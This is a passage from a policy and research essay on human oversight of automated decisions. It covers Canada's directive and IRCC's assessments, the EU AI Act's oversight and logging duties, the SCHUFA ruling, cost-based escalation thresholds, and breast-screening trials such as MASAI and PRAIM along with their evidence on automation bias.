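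The system's assessment gave it a raw score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. On the current scale, 58 is 34% of the maximum, and the mitigation deduction lowers it to 29%, so the system is at Level II either way. An earlier assessment by IRCC (2023) had a raw score of 52 but only 35 points for mitigation, and received no deduction. The two assessments are not directly comparable because the secretariat has changed the questions and scoring over the years, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* explains.

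### Whether people can do the oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that governments rely too heavily on rules like Canada's. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that a person be able to override the software, and others require "meaningful" human involvement.

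Green objects that people often cannot do what these policies ask of them. They tend to defer to a system's advice when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often replace a good recommendation with a worse decision. Telling them to use their judgement does not show them which recommendations are wrong. Experiments with radiologists have measured some of these effects.

He also argues that an ineffective requirement can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt without making it safe. A department can answer criticism of the system by pointing to the officer who makes the final decision, and the officer may then take the blame for mistakes that the department or its supplier caused.

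Green proposes shifting the burden from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

Canada's directive already requires part of this. Departments must publish an assessment before launch, explain why they want to automate and, from Level II, obtain peer review. But the April 2023 text does not require them to test whether officers catch the system's mistakes. At Level IV, a department must verify that staff have completed their training, which is much easier than verifying that they can spot a wrong recommendation. The European Union's AI Act at least requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias.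 Planting errors, as already proposed for testing people who approve an AI agent's actions, would provide the evidence Green wants.

One reply to Green is that human review has value even when it catches few errors, because it makes a decision easier to contest. An officer can give reasons, consider a missing document and change the result. A refused applicant also has an identifiable decision to challenge in the Federal Court.

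*Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023) shows the value and the limits of this. An applicant for a work permit argued that Chinook, a tool that displays application data to officers, had produced the refusal. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the issue was whether it was reasonable, regardless of any contribution from artificial intelligence. (IRCC maintains that Chinook contains none.) The applicant got a court to examine the officer's decision, but that kind of review may never reach the rule that sorted the application beforehand. According to the 2023 assessment, the department may also keep a system's rules secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system, which would make them even harder to challenge.

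The reply is strongest as an argument for a right of appeal. A department could let people contest decisions by offering a prompt human review to anyone who asks, without having an officer approve every case. The case for requiring a person to make each decision also assumes that the person improves it, which Green disputes. IRCC's approach to refusals avoids some of his criticism, because officers assess those cases themselves instead of approving a machine's recommendation. His criticism applies more directly to the automated eligibility findings, which officers rarely have reason to reopen.

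### What is known about compliance

IRCC reports that it has published more assessments than any other federal department. Its parliamentary answer lists seven, and the Open Government Portal lists four more, bringing the total to at least 11. The additional four cover work permits under a youth exchange programme, passport processing, facial recognition for passports, and study permit extensions.

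Working out how many assessments are missing requires a list of all the systems that should have one, as well as a count of those published. In 2025 the government published an early version of a federal AI register, compiled from sources such as existing assessments, parliamentary answers and access-to-information requests. The need to use such requests suggests that no complete central list existed. Even a full AI register might omit some systems, because the directive also covers ordinary rule-based software.

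Departments may also disagree with the secretariat about which systems need an assessment. IRCC lists several tools that assign applications to officers using rules written by officers, and marks the assessment "not required" because the tools neither make nor recommend a decision. But under the scope guide, even a simple system can fall under the directive if its rules are built on human judgement, and the sorting that the guide expressly exempts uses criteria set in legislation, such as age or province. Some of IRCC's tools may be exempt because they predate April 2020. For any newer ones, IRCC's reason seems too broad, since sorting can affect how closely an officer examines an application.

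The quality of peer review varies too. IRCC's published review of its visitor visa models dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and IRCC's *Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the directive asks about. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* records that data scientists at Canada's foreign ministry reviewed the youth exchange model. The directive permits this, though a reviewer from another department is less independent than one from outside government.

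Systems that predate the 2025 amendments had until 24 June 2026 to meet the new requirements, according to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*. A department that cannot comply may ask a government-wide technology review board for an exception. If a department fails to comply without an exception, the directive allows any measure available under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considers appropriate, but sets no fixed penalty.

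## Human oversight and record-keeping under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight and logging legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Unlike Canada's directive, the Act also binds private companies. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers must build systems that people can oversee and that keep logs. Deployers must assign competent people to oversee them and must keep the logs under their own control. For these duties, the Act uses a single high-risk category instead of four levels like Canada's.

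### How a system comes to count as high-risk

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under EU product law. Many medical devices fall into this group. The second is when the system's use appears in Annex III, which lists uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. The list includes software that filters job applications.

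A provider can claim an exception for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk and does only a limited task, such as a narrow procedural step or preparatory work for an assessment someone else makes. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exception never covers profiling, which includes predicting how well someone will perform at work, so a program that scores applicants would not qualify. The provider decides for itself whether the exception applies, but it must document its reasons and register the system.

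Adding a person to the process does not change whether an AI system is classified as high-risk. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification, and its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out for consultation in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the draft treats human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems that has no effect on their classification. An employer therefore can't avoid the high-risk classification for a scoring tool by having a recruiter sign every rejection.

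### When the duties apply

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it, taking effect on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk through product law. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of the articles on oversight and logging.

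Systems already on the market on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The relevant date is when the provider first sold that type and model. An employer could therefore buy a CV-screening tool in 2029 and have none of these duties if the provider sold the first copy in 2027. A provider that often rebuilds its model will probably lose this exemption, which creates an odd incentive to leave old models unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

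### What an overseer must be able to do

*Article 14* in the European Commission's edition requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse an output
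- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For a CV-screening tool, a safe halt would presumably mean that waiting applications go to a recruiter instead of lapsing.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the law of oversight, points out that Article 14 requires that a person be able to override the system, but not that a person be present. Both prior approval and monitoring can therefore comply. Canada's directive is stricter on this point at its two highest levels.

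The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a station camera against a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 10% of them. About 10 false matches get past both checkers if their mistakes are independent, but as many as 100 do if the same close lookalikes fool both. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, although a false match in those fields can lead to an arrest.

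*Article 26* in the European Commission's edition sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator. An employer that uses the system to screen CVs must tell applicants that it does so.

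The Act does not specify how many cases an overseer may handle in an hour, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. An employer could receive an excellent review screen from the provider but give each recruiter only ten seconds per applicant. "Necessary support" arguably includes enough time, but the text is unclear on this point.

### What the log must contain

*Article 12* in the European Commission's edition requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. For most systems, the Act defines these events only by their purpose. The log must capture what is relevant to:

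- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- the provider's monitoring of the system after sale
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

These purposes concern the safety of the system as a whole, so an employer that also wants to explain individual decisions has to plan its log for that. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act never defines "traceability", which is the aim of Article 12.

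For remote biometric identification, the Act requires logs to record at least when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. Because this minimum covers only inputs that matched, the operator need not keep pictures of everyone who walked past, but an investigator can't use such a log to find wanted people whom the system missed. The minimum also omits the strength of the match and the escalation threshold, so an operator that wants to examine borderline matches has to record more than the Act requires.

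Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule for providers, and Article 26 contains the rule for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

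Providers must keep technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*. After a few years, an investigator might therefore learn how a CV-screening model was built but find no record of what it did with a particular CV.

### Reconstructing one rejected application

Suppose an employer uses a tool that extracts facts from each CV, scores the applicant from 0 to 100 and recommends rejection below a threshold. A recruiter makes the final decision. The log for one unsuccessful applicant might look like this:

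| Field | Entry | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Application | No. 1047, accounts assistant | Which person and job the record concerns |
| Input | CV received 3 March 2028, 09:12, copy kept | What the applicant submitted |
| System version | Extractor 4.1, scoring model 2.3 | Which software to rerun |
| Extracted facts | Two years of bookkeeping, one diploma | What the scoring model received |
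| Score | 57 | How the model rated the applicant |
| Threshold | 60, in force since 1 March | How the score became a recommendation |
| Recommendation | Reject | What the recruiter saw |
| Reviewer | Recruiter 12 | Who was responsible |
| Time on the case | 6 March, 14:20:05 to 14:20:11 | Whether a real review was possible |
| Reviewer's action | Accepted, no facts corrected | Whether the recruiter changed anything |
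| Outcome | Rejection email, 6 March, 18:00 | When the decision took effect |

In May the applicant complains that she has six years of experience. An investigator checks the stored CV and confirms this. The extractor had misread a two-column layout and missed a four-year job. He corrects her years of experience, reruns the same version of the scoring model and gets 71, which is above the threshold. The extraction error therefore caused the recommendation, which the recruiter accepted after six seconds. The investigator can now search for other two-column CVs that extractor 4.1 processed.

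Three of these fields are easy to leave out. Without the **system version**, the investigator might rerun the CV on an April update and get a score of 64 even with the wrong experience. He then couldn't tell whether the original 57 came from the missing job or from the older model, or which other applicants to contact.

Without the threshold, he would know that the tool recommended rejection but not whether a score of 71 would have changed that. He also wouldn't know that the employer had raised the threshold from 55 to 60 two days before the application arrived, and that the same uncorrected score would therefore have passed in February.

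Without the reviewer's time on the case, the log would show only that a person accepted the recommendation. Six seconds is too short for a recruiter to read a CV, though she might have read it earlier in another program. A long time also proves little, since she might have left the case open while doing something else. Times are more informative across many cases. If she closed 300 cases in half an hour, her employer can't plausibly claim that she reviewed each one carefully.

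The Act does not name the version, the threshold or the recruiter's time as fields that a CV-screening tool must log. A regulator could argue that traceability requires the version and the threshold. The recruiter's time is more doubtful, especially if she works in a separate program, because the logging duty covers events that the high-risk system records. The extraction step might fall outside the Act if the employer bought it separately, since it only converts CVs into a common format.

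Practical guidance is more specific. The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, recommends recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' changes. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites a security standard from OWASP, a non-profit, under which logs of an AI system's security-critical actions include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. *Agentic process evidence* also stresses that keeping a log does not fulfil the separate duty of oversight. In the example, oversight was poor even though the log is nearly complete.

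### How long to keep it

The stored CV that revealed the error is also a privacy risk. If the employer receives 20,000 applications a year, it holds about 10,000 CVs at any time under a six-month limit and 200,000 under a ten-year limit. Most belong to people it never hired, and one security breach could expose them all. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) therefore requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

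Deleting everything after six months would make discrimination harder to detect. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on hiring software, describes a rule of thumb from American regulators, who look for possible bias if a group's selection rate is below 80% of the majority's. Suppose a tool recommends 30% of applicants generally but, over six months, only 6 of 30 from one ethnic group. The group's rate is 20%, two-thirds of the general rate. But a tool that gave every applicant a 30% chance would recommend six or fewer out of 30 about 16% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. If the pattern continued for two years, the tool would have recommended 24 of 120, and a result that low would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

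The employer doesn't need 120 CVs for this calculation. It could delete each CV after the period for complaints and keep a row with the score, version, threshold and outcome, but not the applicant's name. Data on ethnic origin is harder to handle because the law gives it special protection. The 2026 amendments allow its use to detect bias only where strictly necessary and where other data wouldn't be enough, and require its deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

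The employer could also keep a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, for each deleted CV. If an applicant complained and sent her own copy, the employer could use the code to check whether it was the same file. This would cost little, but it works only for applicants who keep the original file.

### When a score is the decision

The GDPR already applies to such an employer. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

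Many organisations assumed they could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this option in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

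The Court disagreed, on the facts as the German court had described them. When a consumer applied for a loan, the bank almost always refused if the score was too low. The score therefore played a "determining role", and producing it was itself an automated decision under Article 22. The Court reasoned that otherwise the agency would owe people no explanation, because it had not decided anything, and the bank could not give one, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

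Having a person sign off on a decision thus doesn't establish that an organisation's software only recommends, because that depends on how strongly the person relies on the output. This is awkward for a company that sells scores, since the legal status of its product depends partly on its customers' behaviour. The same CV score could count as a decision if an employer rejects everyone below 60, but as advice if another employer's recruiters read every CV.

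The Court did not specify what percentage counts as "almost all". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes how much the Court relied on the German court's description of the banks' practice. Some of the Court's reasoning fits less well where an employer runs its own tool, since the employer both makes the decision and has access to the method.

A high rate of agreement does not prove that a score determines the outcome either. Suppose recruiters reject 99% of applicants who score below 60. They might be following the score or reaching the same view from the CV. The employer could find out by hiding the score in a random half of cases. If recruiters reject 98% of low scorers without seeing the score, the score makes little difference. If they reject only 80%, it changes the result for about one low scorer in five. The judgment does not require this experiment, but its result would be better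 evidence than a signature.

The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems take a similar approach. According to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site, a tool may be high-risk if decision-makers systematically rely on its rankings or scores, even when a person formally adopts the decision. High-risk systems must meet design, oversight and logging requirements, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits the decision unless an exception applies.

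### Whether overseers must be shown to catch errors

The main criticism of Article 14 is that it requires conditions for effective oversight but no test of whether overseers catch mistakes. Even if a provider supplies explanations, an override and a stop button, and the deployer trains its staff, the staff may still approve nearly everything. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) objects, as Ben Green did to Canada's rule, that people often oversee algorithms badly.

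Being aware of automation bias may not prevent it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, with and without AI help. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This suggests that expertise alone gives limited protection, though it doesn't show that the AI made the clinicians worse overall, because the figure is a share of errors rather than of all cases.

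Defenders of the Act can reply that a single pass mark would make little sense for systems as different as border cameras and exam software. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds are hard to set without an agreed measure of "safe enough", but argues that the Act's standard of effective oversight can protect people better than a rule that only requires a person in the decision process. On this view, the law sets the goal, and standards and guidance supply the detail.

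Some detail on the Act's oversight and logging requirements is now available. A draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for public comment until 20 August 2026. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that standards can require tamper-evident logs with synchronised clocks, and screens where operators can inspect the main variables, override an output and record their decision. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on Article 14. The 2026 amendments still require the Commission to issue guidelines on the oversight and logging articles.

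*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, such as whether the tool shows several alternative outputs instead of a single prediction and whether more than one person oversees each case. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wants deployers to have a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervention and an escalation route, and warns that an organisation chart cannot replace these.

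These measures make oversight easier to carry out and audit, but an employer could adopt all of them without learning how many errors its recruiters catch. The employer could test its recruiters by planting errors that have a known answer, such as a four-year job missing from an applicant's record, even though nobody can say for certain who the best applicant was. If recruiters corrected 30 of 50 planted errors, and the tool made 100 similar errors a year, about 40 applicants a year would still go through with an incorrect record.

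## Breast screening and the choice of which cases go to a person

Breast screening provides unusually good evidence on which cases a person should check, because researchers can find out later which women had cancer. Screening programmes regularly invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the programme recalls the woman for further tests if they suspect cancer. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, and many countries are short of radiologists. Software that scores each scan for risk could spare radiologists much of this reading if programmes knew which scans still needed one or two radiologists.

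### A threshold based on costs

C. K. Chow, an early researcher in character recognition, worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to decide. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of Chow's rule, which is that the classifier should hand over a case once the expected loss from answering reaches the loss from handing it over.

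Let $p$ be the probability that the machine's answer is wrong, $C$ the cost of an error that nobody corrects, $c$ the cost of a review, and $h$ the probability that the reviewer gets the case wrong. Accepting the machine's answer costs $pC$ on average. A review costs $c$ and still leaves an error with probability $h$, so its average cost is $c + hC$. The case should go to a person when

$$pC > c + hC, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{C} + h.$$

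With $C = 1{,}000$, $c = 5$ and $h = 1\%$, the escalation threshold is 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%. A case with a 3% chance of error has an expected cost of 30 without review and 15 with it, so it should go to a person. At a 1% chance of error, the expected cost is 10 without review and still 15 with it, so the machine's answer should stand.

In this example, the reviewer's error rate adds twice as much to the threshold as the price of the review. Even if reviews were free, cases where the machine's chance of error is below 1% should stay with the machine, because the reviewer would make more mistakes on them than the machine.

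### Missed cancers and false recalls

In screening, missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman. Let $q$ be the probability that a woman has cancer. Suppose a missed cancer carries a loss of 1,000, a false recall a loss of 50, and a reading a loss of 5. Suppose also that a radiologist misses 20% of cancers and recalls 2% of healthy women.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Clear the scan without a reading | $1{,}000q$ |
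| Recall the woman without a reading | $50(1-q)$ |
| Have a radiologist read it | $5 + 200q + (1-q)$ |

Reading is the cheapest option when $q$ is between about 0.75% and 18%. Below that range, a reading costs more than it saves. Above it, a radiologist who misses a fifth of cancers would wrongly clear too many women. But radiologists probably miss fewer cancers when a scan looks very suspicious. If they miss only 5% of the cancers in such scans, the upper limit rises to 44%.

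The lower limit depends heavily on the cost of a missed cancer. If that cost is 5,000 instead of 1,000, the limit falls to 0.15%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that such costs are usually unknown in practice. A programme that uses a threshold has still made a judgement about them, even if only implicitly.

### Limited reading time and miscalibrated scores

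A threshold may select more cases than reviewers have time for. If a programme has 10,000 scans and time for 800 reviews, it should rank the scans by the expected saving from a review, $(p-h)C - c$, and review the top 800. When costs and reviewer error are the same for every case, this is the same as ranking by $p$. Otherwise the order can differ. With $h$ at 1% and equal review costs, a scan with a 5% chance of an error costing 1,000 should come before one with a 10% chance of an error costing 200.

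Ranking also works despite some kinds of miscalibration. If the software reports half the true risk for every case, the order is unchanged and the same 800 scans go to a radiologist. Under a 1.5% threshold, however, every case with a true risk between 1.5% and 3% would go unreviewed.

Scores far from the threshold can be quite inaccurate without doing harm, because Chow's rule requires only knowing which side of the threshold a case is on (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). Near the threshold, accuracy matters, and it can change when the software moves to a new hospital. Google ran its mammography system in shadow mode at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live scans differed so much from earlier data that the threshold had to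 be recalibrated.

Software updates can have a similar effect. In Norwegian data, an older version of one system gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version to 93.5%, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. A programme may therefore have to choose its threshold again after an update.

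### Learning where the human is better

The formula above uses one error rate for the reviewer, but radiologists may do well on the scans that are hard for the software, or they may find the same scans hard. "Learning to defer" methods use past decisions to estimate which cases the person is more likely than the software to get right, and send those cases to the person.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023) applied this idea to medical scans with a Google system called CoDoC. CoDoC uses the score from an existing diagnostic model and does not process the scan itself. It learns from past cases that record the score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, and estimates for each score whether the model or the clinicians do better. It smooths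 these estimates because a small set of past cases may contain only a few dozen cancers.

The researchers tested CoDoC on records of 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015. With deferred cases going to the usual double reading, CoDoC cut false positives by 25%, matched the number of cancers found, and reduced the readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. It deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the diagnostic model was weaker, although it had no data on age.

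Deferral doesn't always help. On chest X-rays from Bangladesh, CoDoC improved three of five commercial tuberculosis systems but not the other two, which were already much better than the radiologists. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues trained the deferral model on the test data, it barely improved on using those two systems alone.

These tests used old records, and the English radiologists had formed their opinions without seeing an AI score. In live use, a radiologist would know that the software had deferred a scan, and might read it differently.

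### One radiologist or two in MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, which concentrated second readings on the riskiest scans. An earlier meta-analysis had found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading, or about one more cancer for every 2,300 second readings.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read scans with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan without them. They were told to recall women in the riskiest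 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, reported how cancers were distributed across the scores after about 80,000 women had enrolled:

| Risk score | Scans | Radiologists | Cancers found | Scans per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
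| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The software's settings should have given each score to about a tenth of scans. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that only 7.2% of scans in the full trial scored 10. A drawback of a fixed threshold is that the amount of work it creates depends on the local scans.

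The next table combines their results with the final ones from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
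|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false recalls. The trial's main aim was to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial met its aim but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

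The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity, because sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening detects. However, 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, and each group had only three cases of the least aggressive grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts.

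The radiologists also rejected many of the software's strongest warnings. In the first analysis, they recalled 189 of the 490 women with extra-high-risk scans, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Those 136 women were 28% of the 490. At that rate, automatic recall is the better choice in the earlier cost example if radiologists miss 20% of cancers, but having a radiologist read the scan is better if they miss 5%. Automatic recall would have brought back another 301 women, most of them presumably healthy.

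MASAI compared two complete procedures, so it can't separate the effect of the scores and marks from the effect of using fewer readers. All the readings were done at one centre, mostly by experienced radiologists, so other programmes may not get the same results.

### A label and an alert in PRAIM

The German PRAIM study was larger but did not assign women at random. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the AI software.

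Vara's software tagged about 57% of scans as normal before anyone read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious. The remaining scans had no tag or alert. Using the software's result only when its confidence is high resembles CoDoC's approach, but in PRAIM two radiologists still read every scan.

The alert appeared on 2,233 scans, and radiologists changed their assessment on 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count these as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, though the other reader might have caught some of them.

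The groups are hard to compare because radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan. Some used it for scans tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom tool they wanted. As a result, more of the suspicious scans ended up in the control group. The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis to adjust for which radiologists read a scan and whether it was tagged normal.

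| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

Radiologists found more cancers in the AI group with or without the adjustment, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends entirely on it. Eisemann and colleagues checked the adjustment in several ways, including a placebo analysis that showed almost no effect, as expected. These checks can't rule out bias from unrecorded reasons for choosing a viewer. For instance, a radiologist might have noticed a lump and then opened the more familiar software. Random assignment would have prevented this problem, so the similar detection result from MASAI, a randomized trial, is valuable. Eisemann and colleagues also had no data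 yet on interval cancers.

### When the machine's suggestion is wrong

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to bad advice by showing them mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

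A radiologist can choose the wrong category and still correctly recall the woman, so these figures do not mean that wrong suggestions would cause radiologists to miss most cancers. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

In a later experiment, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, with and without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings in both cases. Experience seems to have protected readers better here than in the mammography experiment, though the groups were small.

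Automation bias can also affect a reader's confidence without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists reading mammograms and found that those who changed only their confidence mostly did so because they trusted the AI over their first judgement. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* notes that some people do the opposite and reject good advice because it comes from an algorithm.

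### Why the reviewer's error rate is not fixed

The threshold formula treats $h$ as a fixed property of the reviewer. Once reviewers see the machine's answer, their error rate depends on whether that answer is right. Let $h_r$ be their error rate when the machine is right and $h_w$ their error rate when it is wrong. A review then leaves an error with probability $(1-p)h_r + p\,h_w$, and the case should go to a person when

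$$p > \frac{c/C + h_r}{1 + h_r - h_w}.$$

If both rates are 1%, the threshold is 1.5%, as before. If $h_r$ stays at 1% but reviewers follow wrong answers as often as the very experienced readers did in the mammography experiment ($h_w$ = 54.5%), the threshold rises to 3.2%. With the inexperienced readers' rate of 80.2%, it rises to 7.2%. Reviews become less worthwhile because the reviewer corrects fewer of the machine's mistakes. Out of 200 wrong answers, a reviewer with an $h_w$ of 1% would let 2 through, while one with an $h_w$ of 54.5% would let 109 through.

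PRAIM contains a hint of this effect. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, they spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. But with so few cancers and no random assignment, the difference in detection could also be due to chance or to differences between the scans.

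The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the scores to influence their decisions, hoping that a low score would discourage false recalls and a high score would make readers less likely to miss a cancer. Lång and colleagues saw no sign of harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate did not rise. That is good evidence that readers did not accept too many false alarms, but a reader reassured by a low score would miss cancers instead. The later finding on interval cancers is more relevant to that risk and suggests that any such harm was small or outweighed by other benefits.

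Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on AI over time. That could change $h$ even if the software stayed the same. Tired reviewers or heavy caseloads could also raise $h$. A programme should measure $h$ on the kinds of scans it escalates, with the same information on the screen as in routine use, and again after major changes.

Programmes can also reduce the software's influence by having radiologists record a judgement before they see its output. PRAIM's alert worked this way, and MASAI's readers looked at each scan before turning on the software's marks. But in both studies, readers could see some of the software's results in advance, as a "normal" tag in PRAIM or a risk score in MASAI.

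### Leaving scans unread

At least one radiologist read each scan in MASAI, and two read each scan in PRAIM, so neither study directly shows what would happen if software cleared scans alone.

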